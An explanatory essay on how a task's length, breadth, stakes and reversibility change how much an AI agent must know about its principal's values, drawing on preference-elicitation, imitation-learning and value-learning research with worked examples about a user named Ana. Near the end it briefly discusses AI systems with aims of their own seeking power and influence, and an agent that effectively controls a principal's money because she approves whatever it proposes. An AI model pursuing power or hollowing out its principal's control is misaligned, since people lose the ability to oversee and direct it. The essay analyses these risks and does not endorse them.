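# How task length, breadth, stakes and reversibility affect what an AI agent must know about its principal's values

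## What does it mean for an agent to need more knowledge of someone's values?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts on behalf of a person or organization, for example by buying things, answering messages, moving money or filing forms. Economists and lawyers call that person or organization the principal. They use "agent" for people, such as solicitors, as well as for software. The agents discussed here are AI systems, with occasional comparisons to human ones.

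An agent needs some idea of what its principal wants in order to serve them, but requests usually leave most of it out. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London, which omits the budget, the preferred departure time and the tolerance for layovers. Even a more capable model would have to ask the traveller about these or infer them from flights she chose before.

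The agent does not know all of the traveller's value structure, meaning the things she cares about and how much of one she would give up for another. A trade-off weight expresses each such exchange as a number, such as twenty euros for an hour less in transit. The agent's value knowledge is the part of the value structure that it knows.

An open-ended task may well require an agent to know more about someone's values than an errand does. But people call a task open-ended for different reasons: it takes years, it affects many parts of a life, its stakes are high, or its result can't be undone. Raising a child has all four properties, which is perhaps why they are so easy to confuse. Many tasks have only one of them, and there is no reason to assume in advance that each property makes the same demand on the agent.

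### Four properties of a task

A task's horizon (H or T in formulas) is its length, measured in time or successive decisions. Its breadth (d) is the number of separate things the principal cares about that the task affects. The stakes are the difference in value to the principal between the task's best and worst outcomes. On this definition, a choice within a serious matter can be low-stakes, such as choosing between two equally good heart surgeons. Reversibility is how fully somebody can undo an action's effects, and how much time, effort or money that takes.

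Some of these distinctions already appear in the literature on delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that someone might hand to an agent. Three of them, duration, criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and reversibility, correspond closely to horizon, stakes and reversibility as defined above. The list also includes contextuality (how much history and awareness of the surroundings the task requires) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference rather than fact).

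Breadth is not on their list, and the closest entries measure something else. Complexity is about difficulty and tends to increase with the number of sub-steps, but a tax return has many sub-steps and serves roughly one wish. Subjectivity is closer to the topic of values, but their example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, which is very narrow. They also use the phrase "open-ended delegation" to mean the authority to break up an objective and pursue sub-goals. An agent could have complete freedom of method even in a narrow task, such as sorting a photo archive.

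Other recent work shows how readily the properties blur. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much of each occupation's work AI agents could take over, covers 18,796 tasks and finds that full delegation is likeliest for those that take a human about twelve minutes. Long tasks do worse, on its account, because they bundle several steps, including judgement and sign-off, and a single step that needs a human holds back the whole. If so, the trouble lies in what the extra hours contain, and length is only a rough sign of it. (Language models estimated both the minutes and the delegability, so the curve is a picture of how models see task length.)

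*Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) treats "stakes and reversibility" as a single factor in how much of a decision an agent can safely take over. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, varies severity and reversibility separately across its five tasks. In one task, the agent compares three internship offers on salary, commute, remote flexibility and project opportunities. The student can ignore the recommendation, so the task is reversible, but it depends on reading her preferences. In another, the agent emails a professor using context the student has supplied, and nobody can unsend the email.

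### How many, how exactly, by when

Like "open-ended", "more knowledge" needs to be defined carefully. An agent might need to know more of the principal's trade-offs, know the same trade-offs more exactly, or know them sooner.

The number of trade-offs is the easiest to picture. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user's wishes for a piece of work as n features. The language model asks about k of them, and each such question is called a query. It guesses the other n − k. The user is better off with fewer questions and a result closer to what she wanted.

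Precision is the largest error, ε, that the agent may have in the weights. Researchers often set it indirectly by limiting regret, which is how much worse the agent does than some stated standard. *RIGA* (2023), a method for choosing among complex options, queries the decision-maker until the worst-case regret drops below a tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the queries continue until the choice is certain to be the best one.

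The two measures interact, and learning theory has formulas for how many queries a given precision takes. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) give a medical example in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Their program asks a pregnant woman about her preferences and then recommends a course of prenatal testing, based on a decision model with 108 possible outcomes. Using preferences recorded from 51 women, they found that the program needed on average between 2.3 and 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. When they lowered the allowed expected loss but kept the decision and the possible outcomes the same, the average rose to between 5.9 and 9.0.

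Timing is separate from both. An agent that books flights must know the traveler's preferences about layovers before it pays, but it can start searching without them. Asking earlier is not always better, because an agent that asks everything on the first day will have some outdated answers by the time it uses them. Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, point out that people's preferences change, so one may want to store only the core that stays fairly stable.

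### Facts, skill and supervision

None of these measures counts knowledge of facts. In the prenatal case, for example, one of the two tests in the model is more accurate and available earlier in the pregnancy but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. A doctor can look up these facts once for all patients. But how a particular woman weighs a miscarriage against the birth of a child with Down's syndrome is not in any textbook, and Chajewska and colleagues found that this considerably influenced which course was best for her. They criticise recommending testing to every woman over 35 because it applies one set of values to everybody.

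Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, point out that models of probability stay relatively stable from one problem to the next, while the principal's preferences may be different each time. An agent can still start with some information about a new person's likely preferences. The prenatal program, for example, began with a distribution of preferences estimated from other women and narrowed it down by asking questions.

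The skill a task requires is also different from the knowledge of values it requires. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy (how much they can change their surroundings), goal complexity and generality, which are all properties of the agent rather than the task. One of its examples is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, which has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. AlphaGo is extremely skilled, but it needs very little knowledge of anyone's values because its only aim is to maximise its probability of winning. By contrast, deciding which of two old friends somebody should see on her only free evening takes almost no skill but a fair amount of knowledge about her.

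Of these, supervision is the easiest to mistake for value knowledge, because risky tasks seem to call for both. Tomašev and colleagues respond to irreversibility and high stakes mainly with more oversight. When an irreversible and critical sub-task fails, their framework stops the work or passes it to a human. In fields such as health care, it grants access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. These precautions guard against all kinds of mistakes, including ones unrelated to values. If a manager tells an agent to delete last year's customer database, the agent knows what she wants, and someone checks its work in case it deletes this year's instead. Supervision can also teach the agent about a person's values, since rejecting a proposed step reveals something about her preferences, but a task may need a great deal of checking and very little value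 knowledge.

### Knowing enough to choose

Suppose Ana asks her agent to rent one of three flats that are alike in everything she cares about except rent and her commute.

| Flat | Rent per month | Journey each way |
|---|---|---|
| North | €900 | 50 minutes |
| Centre | €1,200 | 20 minutes |
| South | €1,250 | 35 minutes |

The agent can rule out South without asking Ana anything, because Centre is both cheaper and nearer to her work. Centre costs €300 a month more than North but is half an hour nearer to work each way, so the agent only needs to ask whether she would pay the extra rent for the shorter commute. If she would, it takes Centre, and otherwise North. Either way, it makes the choice she would have made, without learning about her savings, her plans for the next decade or her feelings on balconies.

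Decision relevance means that an agent needs only the knowledge of values that could change its choice. In the same example, let w be the value to Ana, in euros a month, of taking a minute off the one-way journey. Centre is better for her when 30w is greater than 300, so when w is above 10. An agent that believes w is 12 when it is really 25 is badly wrong about Ana but still picks the right flat. An agent that believes w is 9.5 when it is really 10.5 is nearly right about her but picks the wrong flat, though the mistake costs her the equivalent of only €15 a month (30 × 0.5). So when two options are close, an agent needs very precise knowledge of values only if it must find the best option rather than one that is nearly as good.

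Dong and colleagues build a rule for language-model agents on this idea, which goes back to the decision theory of the 1960s. The value of a query q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

where b is the agent's present belief about what the user wants, b_y is its belief after the answer y, p(y) is the probability of that answer, and V is the expected value of the best action under a given belief. The agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of the question to the user.

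In Ana's case, say the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that w is 20 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 5. Centre is €300 a month better for her than North if w is 20, and €150 a month worse if w is 5. Without asking, the agent takes Centre, for an expected gain over North of 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 150, or €120 a month. If it asks, it takes Centre only when Centre is better, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 300, or €180 a month. Asking is therefore worth €60 a month. Asking about balconies is worth nothing, because no answer would change which flat the agent takes.

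An older literature studies partial elicitation, in which an agent asks its principal about only some of her preferences. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, observes that an agent can usually make an optimal decision without knowing all of them. For example, it doesn't need to know how much the principal values an outcome that cannot happen in the case at hand. An attribute that barely varies among the options also matters little. If every available flight costs between $500 and $510, as in an example from Ha and Haddawy's work on incremental elicitation, the agent can ignore price.

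Their medical test case compared 1,022 plans for treating blood clots in the deep veins, which differed in cost and in the risk of death, lung embolism and bleeding. The program first discarded every plan that was no better than some other plan on any of these four counts, which left 91. Adding a trade-off between bleeding and embolism reduced these to 25, and adding a second trade-off that included death reduced them to 4. None of these steps required a trade-off between health and money.

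*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) tests a method on a problem similar to the flats example, using a database of 186 rental apartments, and on a car-rental problem. A full description of one user's preferences about cars took 378 numbers. With simulated users, fewer than forty queries reduced the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05. Most of that reduction came from easy questions about a few features at a time. The regret reached zero only with strategies that also included harder questions about whole outcomes, which determine how much one group of features counts against another.

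An agent that evaluates questions one at a time can fail to learn what it needs to know. Boutilier constructs a case in which the user loves some pair out of six outcomes, the agent does not know which pair, and a seventh outcome is safe and fairly good. No single answer would make the agent abandon the safe option, so an agent that looks only one question ahead asks nothing, even though a well-chosen series of questions would have led it to a better outcome.

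The other caution matters more for open-ended tasks. All these systems choose from a list of options whose likely effects are laid out beforehand, so they can tell which preferences would not affect the choice. Knowledge that could not change any choice is also useless to an agent that has to find its own options, or that will face decisions next year which nobody can list today, but that agent cannot tell in advance which knowledge that is. This is part of why alignment researchers disagree over whether narrow value learning, which aims at the task in hand, can substitute for the ambitious kind, which aims at everything a person values.

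### Four tasks for Ana

To see what each property does, it helps to have tasks in which the properties come apart. Here are four that Ana might delegate.

| Task | Horizon | Breadth | Stakes | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering her groceries for ten years | Long | Narrow | Low for each order | High: the next order can correct the last |
| Answering all her messages, payments and invitations for one Saturday | One day | Broad | Mixed | Mixed |
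| Choosing between two operations for her | One decision | Narrow | High | None |
| Clearing and selling the contents of her late mother's house | Some weeks | Seemingly narrow | Uncertain | Little or none |

An agent that orders a woman's groceries every week for ten years places about 520 orders, and the same few considerations (price, taste, health and the effort of cooking) matter in nearly all of them. An agent that handles all her affairs for one Saturday may need to know about more of her values, because it may have to turn down a cousin's wedding invitation, pay a disputed bill, answer her employer and decide whether a friend who writes at length wants advice or company.

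The operation involves a single choice. Suppose that choice depends on only two things, the chance of lasting pain and the chance of losing some movement in her hand. The agent knows from the start that the choice is serious and irreversible.

In the house example, the agent does not know how much is at stake. Most of the contents are worth little to anyone, but they may include a box of letters that Ana would not part with for the price of everything else. She may not even know the box exists. An agent that knows furniture prices well could still sell the desk for a fair sum with the letters in the drawer.

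## Does a longer task need more knowledge of values?

The most natural reason to think a long task needs better knowledge of values is that small errors can add up. Ana's grocery agent could get every one of its 520 or so weekly orders slightly wrong over ten years, with an error too small to notice in any one week.

### Small errors over many steps

The worry is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a task has H steps, and at each step the agent misjudges how much an action is worth to Ana by at most ε (here an amount of value, which results from errors in the trade-off weights). Its estimate of a whole plan is then wrong by at most Hε. The agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate. At worst, it overrates that plan by Hε and underrates the plan Ana would have chosen by another Hε, so

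V(Ana's plan) − V(agent's plan) ≤ 2Hε.

If ε is 50 cents, Ana loses at most €1 on each order, or €52 in a year and €520 in ten. To keep the ten-year loss to €52, the agent would have to reduce ε to five cents. By this calculation, the agent's knowledge must be ten times as exact for a task ten times as long.

But the longer task also has more at stake. Suppose the best and worst baskets the agent might buy in a week differ by €20 in their value to Ana. The stakes are then €1,040 over one year and €10,400 over ten, and the agent loses at most a twentieth of them in either case. It needed greater precision only because Ana allowed it the same loss in euros on a task with ten times as much to lose. Isolating the effect of length requires holding the total stakes fixed, for instance by spreading the same €1,040 over 520 smaller orders with €2 at stake in each. An agent that misjudges these by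 the same proportion as before (five cents out of €2) loses at most €52, the same as over 52 orders.

Li, Wang and Yang (2021) also hold the total fixed in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and they cap the total reward for one run of a task at 1, however many steps it has. A single step may carry all of that reward. They proved that the number of practice runs the program needs to become nearly optimal doesn't depend on the number of steps, H, as long as its surroundings respond to its actions in the same way at every step. Other researchers had conjectured in 2018 that the number of practice runs must grow as a power of H.

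The number of runs in that proof grows exponentially with the number of situations the program can meet. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces that number. After enough practice, its program's regret is within logarithmic factors of the best that any program can guarantee on one-step tasks. If the surroundings may respond differently at each step, an extra factor of about √H in the regret is generally unavoidable, because the program must learn a separate set of facts for each of the H steps.

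These results concern knowledge of facts rather than values. Li and colleagues' program receives its reward as it goes along, and Zhou and colleagues' program is given the rules for earning reward in advance. Ana's agent has no reward signal, so it has to learn from Ana what she wants.

### Learning by watching

An agent could learn what its principal wants by watching her shop and copying her, but its errors can compound. For example, a program that copies a human driver may drift slightly, reach a part of the road where the driver never was, and have no example to follow from there. Suppose the program errs with probability p at each of H steps. The chance of at least one error is then at most Hp, and one error can spoil everything after it. If the whole task is worth R, the expected loss is at most RHp. If R grows in proportion to H, the loss can grow with the square of H.

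For this reason, researchers long thought that copying from recordings worked badly for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it can work much better than that. R is the largest total reward possible in one run of the task. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, Π is the set of policies the learner considers, and |Π| is the size of that set. The learner watches n demonstrations, each a complete run of H steps by an expert. Regret is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's.

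If the expert's own rule is in Π, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

H does not appear in this formula because a longer task also means longer demonstrations, which give the learner as many extra chances to catch a bad rule as the rule has to go wrong. A simplified version of the argument shows how this works. Suppose a candidate rule departs from the expert's somewhere in a fraction p of complete runs. In all other runs it does exactly what the expert does, so adopting it lowers expected reward by at most Rp. The chance that n demonstrations all fail to expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates, the learner can therefore eliminate every rule whose p is above log(|Π|/δ)/n, with at most a δ probability of error. Any rule that survives then reduces expected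 reward by at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Suppose the agent starts with 1,000 candidate rules for how Ana shops and must keep its regret below a tenth of R with 95 per cent confidence. The simplified bound then requires 99 demonstrations, whether each covers a month of shopping or a year. If each of the 52 weeks in a year could have its own rule, with 1,000 candidates for each, there would be 1,000⁵² combinations, and the same guarantee would require about 3,600 demonstrations.

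Foster and colleagues set out the four cases in a table. Below, N is the number of candidate rules, or the number of candidates for a single step when each step has its own rule.

| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R, whatever the length | R log N / n | HR log N / n |
| Total reward can grow to H | H log N / n | H² log N / n |

The factor of H in the lower left again comes from the growth in stakes, since each extra step adds to what the learner can lose. Foster and colleagues show that it is unavoidable in that case by constructing a task with only two candidate rules in which every learner has a regret of order H/n. In the upper right, the stakes are fixed, and the factor of H appears because the learner has H rules to learn instead of one.

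The learner can follow "one rule" and still act differently at different steps, provided it uses the same parameters throughout, as a language model does when it applies the same weights to each successive word.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained or borrowed expert neural networks, then trained fresh copies of each network on the expert's recorded behaviour. They varied the run length H from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that long runs were worth no more than short ones. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, regret stayed about the same at all lengths. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, regret fell slightly as the runs got longer, which they attributed to longer recordings containing more examples.

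In their language task, a small language model had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets by closing them all in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, however, regret rose with the number of symbols the model had to add. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the rule becoming more complex. Their rough measure of complexity was the size of the weights in the expert network, which grew with H in the bracket task. In a simple driving game, the weights grew much less with H, and regret rose only a little.

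In words, though, the rule for brackets is to close whichever one you opened last, however long the task is. Keeping track gets harder as the task gets longer, so longer bracket tasks seem to need more skill but no more knowledge of what anyone wants.

### Conditions on the result

The theorem counts complete demonstrations, which makes long tasks look easier to learn than they are. Collecting 99 demonstrations of a weekly shop takes about two years, but nobody will ever have 99 demonstrations of ten years' shopping. Li and colleagues similarly measure practice in batches of H queries. The difficulty mostly goes away if one rule covers every week, because the agent can then treat each week as a separate demonstration. It cannot do this if the rules differ from year to year.

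The agent could also start work and ask Ana as it goes. In DAgger, the standard method of this kind, the learner acts, and the expert then says what she would have done in each situation it reached. How much this helps depends on the recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For groceries, μ is small because one bad basket costs Ana at most €20 and the next order corrects the mistake, whereas R over ten years is €10,400.

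When each step has its own rule, asking along the way replaces R in the regret bound with μ, apart from logarithmic factors. For Ana's groceries, this reduces the bound by a factor of about 520. When one rule covers all steps, μH replaces R instead. For Ana, that is €20 × 520, or €10,400 again, so asking along the way doesn't lower the bound. Where one wrong step can ruin all the rest, as with disasters whose chances compound over time, μ approaches R and asking along the way has no advantage in either case.

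Ana may also be less consistent than the theorem's expert. If she picks at random between two brands, and the agent must match her average result, Foster and colleagues' bound becomes roughly R√(log|Π|/n). This bound is still independent of H if R is fixed, but it shrinks far more slowly as n grows. If log|Π| is 10 and we ignore constants, a regret of one per cent of R requires 1,000 demonstrations from a consistent expert and 100,000 from one who chooses at random. If R grows with H, keeping the regret below a fixed amount can take on the order of H² demonstrations, compared with H for a consistent expert. The number falls to order H when no single action makes the result much better or worse, as measured by a version of μ that also counts actions better than the expert's.

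Genuine mistakes are worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who slips with some probability at every step, and a learner that has to do as well as the expert would without the slips. The number of recordings the learner needs can grow exponentially with H. For example, if Ana put something in her basket by mistake one week in a hundred, only about one ten-year record in 186 would be free of mistakes.

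Asking the expert during the task avoids the exponential growth, even though her answers contain the same proportion of slips. The number of rounds then generally grows as a power of H, and under some further conditions it does not grow at all. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems. With a noisy teacher, models that got feedback on their own attempts did considerably better than those that only copied. An expert's slips seem to be the most important limit on the result for an agent that learns from people, since people often make choices they would take back.

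The theorem also requires the expert's rule to be among the candidates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it isn't. A learner that predicts one step at a time can then end up with an error about H times that of the best rule available to it, where error is measured by a squared distance between the runs that the learner and the expert would produce. Another method avoids this in principle, but it is impractical to compute. For one simple class of models, the paper shows that no efficient method can avoid the problem entirely, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

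*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in simulated walking tasks. The expert knew the exact state of the simulated body, while the learners had only a few recent observations, so no learner could match the expert perfectly. The regret of learners that copied recordings rose strongly as tasks lengthened from 50 to 450 steps. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such rise in similar tasks where the learner could match the expert. Song and colleagues suggest that long tasks may go wrong mainly because the learner can't match the expert, rather than because it has too little data.

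An agent can have the same problem with values. If it represents Ana's preferences using only price, taste and health, but she also dislikes plastic packaging, then none of its candidate rules fully describes what she wants. Watching her for longer won't fix that, though it might reveal that something is missing.

Finally, the actions have to be of a suitable kind. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study actions that vary by degree, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They show that a simple learner's errors can grow exponentially with H even in a system where disturbances normally die away. Their proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. In simulations, programs that committed to several actions at a time did better. So this is again a problem of facts and skill, which a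 robot could have even if it knew what its owner wants.

### From actions to values

An agent can copy someone's actions without knowing her values. If it has only learned to buy oat milk every week because Ana does, it won't know what to buy when the shop runs out. It could work out an answer if it knew how she weighs taste against price. The next question is whether task length is also irrelevant when an agent learns those weights instead of copying actions.

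Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to an answer. Their program uses a person's preferences between pairs of complete runs to estimate the reward behind those preferences. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the run, such as its total cost and total cooking time. The quantity that replaces log|Π| is then of order d log(BR/ε), where B limits the size of the weights and R, in this formula, limits the size of the features. This quantity grows roughly in proportion to d. H does not appear in it, though a longer task can increase it logarithmically if the totals get larger.

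Longer runs are harder for a person to compare. Ana can compare two baskets at a glance, but she would struggle to compare two years of baskets, and a single answer about a whole year would reveal little about which week made the difference. *SP3O* (2026) uses simulated robots to compare a method based on questions about short segments of a run with three methods based on questions about entire runs. As the runs got longer, the reward per step in a swimming task rose for the segment method and fell for the other three. In another task, with a four-legged robot, one of the three also improved and another stayed level. So a longer task may call for questions about shorter segments, even if the number of weights to learn is the same.

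Inferring values from behaviour is harder. Inverse reinforcement learning observes an expert's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a lower bound on the number of samples this takes. For a task of H steps, the bound grows as H² if the environment responds to actions in the same way at every step, and as H³ if its responses can change from step to step. This looks like strong evidence that longer tasks need more knowledge of values.

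*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain such factors. In its analysis, the possible error in the reward at step h is proportional to (H − h)R_max, the most reward that could still follow that step. If Ana buys a large bag of flour, she may want bread this week or a cake at Christmas, and the further ahead she might be planning, the less you can learn from one purchase. But the formula caps the reward per step, not the total, so the stakes grow with H here too. Some of the samples are also used to learn what her actions lead to, which is a question of fact, not of values. And fewer samples are needed if the reward function is the same at every step, much as with one rule for all steps.

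An agent with little data can estimate its principal's values better by assuming that she plans less far ahead than she does. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a planning horizon shorter than the true one often gives better estimates of the reward. They attribute this to the smaller range of behaviour that a shorter horizon allows, which makes the agent less likely to fit its estimate to chance patterns in a small sample.

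### Thirty years of the same decision

Investment offers a cleaner test, because a single number can represent the investor's values. In 1969 the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton showed that, under certain assumptions, the best proportion of shares to hold is the same however long the investor is saving. Under those assumptions, it is wrong to advise people to hold more shares when saving for longer on the grounds that good and bad years will cancel out.

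Suppose Ana's agent divides her savings between a fund of shares and a safe account. It needs to know her relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how much she dislikes risking a given proportion of her wealth. If γ is 3, she would give up about 1.5 per cent of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers it by 10 per cent.

Let s be the proportion in shares, m the premium (how much more shares earn than the safe account in an average year) and v the variance of their yearly return. To a close approximation, a year of investing is worth as much to Ana as a guaranteed growth rate of

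r + sm − ½γs²v,

where r is the safe rate of interest. The second term is the reward for holding shares and the third is the cost to her of the risk. If γ does not depend on her wealth and each year's return is independent of the last, then T years are worth T times this amount. Multiplying by T doesn't change which s is best, and at every horizon the answer is

s = m/(γv).

With a premium of 5 per cent, a volatility of 18 per cent (so v = 0.18² = 0.0324) and γ = 3, the proportion is 0.05/(3 × 0.0324), or about 51 per cent. The agent should hold that proportion whether Ana wants the money in one year or in thirty. Over a longer period, both her expected gain and the uncertainty about her final wealth grow, even though good and bad years partly cancel in the average yearly return.

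As with the groceries, the total loss from an error grows over time but remains the same share of the benefit. If the agent believes that γ is 4, it puts only 39 per cent in shares, and Ana loses the equivalent of 0.08 percentage points of growth a year. Over thirty years this adds up to about 2.4 per cent of her final wealth. But holding shares at all was worth 1.29 points a year to her, so she loses a sixteenth of that benefit whether the period is one year or thirty.

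The result depends on its assumptions, and what the agent must know depends on which ones are relaxed. If bad years for shares tend to precede good ones, the best proportion will usually depend on the horizon, and the agent needs a better model of the market. Ana's future wages matter too, because a steady salary is rather like a safe investment she already owns, so the agent needs to know about her job. The agent can keep γ at 3 in both cases.

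The assumption that γ is constant is different, because it is about Ana. She may become more willing to take risks as she gets richer, or she may want to always keep enough to cover her rent. Over one year her wealth will probably stay near its present level, so the agent can use a single value of γ. Over thirty years her wealth might triple or halve, so the agent needs to know how she feels about risk across that range. If the agent also decides how much she spends each year, it needs to know how she weighs spending now against spending later, which hardly matters in a week-long task.

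### New kinds of decision

In these examples, a longer task requires more knowledge of values when it presents the agent with new kinds of decision. If a task contains K kinds of decision and the agent has m candidate rules for each, then log|Π| = K log m, and H affects the amount to learn only by affecting K. K stays at 1 for ten years if every week's shopping is like the last, but it equals H if every week is unlike all the others, which puts the agent in the right-hand column of Foster and colleagues' table. Most long tasks are presumably somewhere in between, with many repeated decisions and an occasional new one.

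Suppose that in the fourth year a doctor tells Ana that she has high blood pressure and should eat less salt. The agent can look up which foods are salty, but for half the basket it must now also know something it never needed before, which is how much pleasure in eating she would give up for a somewhat lower risk of a stroke. Two years later she has a baby. The agent needs to know whether she wants formula, and how much she would pay for ready meals that save her an hour in the evening, now that an hour is worth far more to her.

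Ten years gave these events time to happen, but they are what creates the need. An agent that Ana hired for a single order in the week after the birth would need to know the same things about feeding the baby. An agent that shopped for somebody whose life stayed the same for ten years could manage with what it learned in the first few months. (Preferences can also change with no such event, and then the agent has to learn the same weights again.)

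The agent also doesn't need to ask Ana in the first week how she would feed a child she may never have. Because it orders weekly, it can ask when the question arises, but it has to notice that the decision is new. If it mistook the first weeks after the birth for a run of unusual orders, it would keep buying food for one person.

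## Can an agent serve long-run aims without knowing long-run values?

An agent that shops for Ana every week can ask her questions as they come up. But if Ana inherits €60,000 at thirty and tells her agent to look after it for her old age, the agent has to act now, before anyone, including Ana, knows what she will want at seventy. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether an agent can do this well without knowing what the money is ultimately for.

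### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of AI system that learn what someone wants. An ambitious learner works out her preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow, and it might spend months or years on steps she would never have taken herself if it thinks they serve her better. A narrow learner learns her current subgoals, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what she would recognise as mistakes, but otherwise it does things roughly her way.

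Christiano thought ambitious learning looked very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that there is always a single fact about what someone wants. A narrow learner avoids most of these problems. But if it only helps with what people are already trying to do, it seems unable to make plans much better than theirs, and people will eventually want AI to make such plans.

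His main answer was that some of the subgoals people have now are very general: to acquire resources, to understand the world better and to stay in control of the AI systems they use. An agent could learn these subgoals and pursue them with all its ingenuity, while its principal decides what the resources are for. It could also learn how she likes to think things through, and help her do so with fewer errors, without knowing what she will conclude.

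In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Rohin Shah describes a narrow learner as one that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, such as choosing food. Learners become more general as the domain widens, and the most general works out someone's life goals and helps her achieve them. Shah's "narrow" therefore mostly means small in breadth, while Christiano's mostly means short in horizon. When a reader pointed out the difference, Shah agreed, but said he had reused the word on purpose because both definitions seemed to him to refer to the same thing.

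Shah's and Christiano's definitions of "narrow" often agree, but not always. An agent that plans Ana's meals to protect her health at eighty is narrow by Shah's definition but close to ambitious by Christiano's. An agent that handles all her affairs for one Saturday, by learning what she wants to get done that day, is narrow by Christiano's definition but fairly general by Shah's.

### Influence first, aims later

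Christiano developed the idea of general subgoals into an argument about the whole of humanity. Suppose, as Christiano (2019) does in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, that AI systems with aims of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as they have, and people should keep 99 per cent on average. (Christiano takes this step from Jessica Taylor's work on games in which the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total.)

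Under the strategy-stealing assumption, AI systems gain no advantage over people from knowing what they want in the long run, even though people don't know what they themselves want. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. The name comes from game theory, but people don't have to copy a rival's strategy. Their own AI makes the same sort of plan as the rival would, and the people get the resulting influence.

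An agent can plausibly serve long-run aims without knowing long-run values, because very different goals call for the same means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies this point to predicting AI behaviour. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still expect it to seek resources and information, if it is minimally rational, because these increase its power to achieve almost anything. If so, an agent can presumably work out which means would help a principal whose final goals it has yet to learn.

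The agent still needs to know something about its user's values. In a comment, Christiano describes the agent as pursuing the kind of resources its user thinks are valuable, "without costs that the user would consider serious". It also has to know what counts as leaving the user in control. If Ana signs whatever her agent puts in front of her, the agent effectively controls her money, even though she formally approves each decision.

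The hardest part is judging how the agent's methods might harm its principal. If the agent may only choose between investment funds, it can do little harm beyond taking too much risk or tying up money that she needs. If it may also advise her on where to live and work, it can save her far more, but it might do so by suggesting a well-paid job in a cheap town where she has no friends. To judge how serious that loss would be to her, it must know how much she values her friends. It needs to know this because its methods now affect more of her life, though her final aims are as unsettled as before.

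### An agent that counts options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a formal version of flexible influence. Their agent neither knows nor guesses what a person's goals are. It has a list of goals she might have, a model of how she would act if she had each of them, and a model of how the world responds. For each goal g on the list, it estimates her capability C(g), which is the probability that she would attain g, discounted for delay. Her power, in bits, is

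I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where ζ is a number greater than 1 that favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, and the agent tends to choose actions that keep people's power high over time.

Suppose Ana might want to buy a flat, retrain as a nurse, open a café or spend a year abroad. If the agent keeps her €60,000 in savings, she has a 90 per cent chance of achieving whichever she chooses, so her power (ignoring delay) is log₂(4 × 0.9²), or about 1.7 bits. If it buys a flat straight away, she is certain to have the flat but can afford none of the others, so her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. The agent therefore favours saving. If she wanted a flat all along, the agent's ignorance has reduced her chance of getting one from 100 to 90 per cent, which seems a reasonable sacrifice for keeping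 the other three options open.

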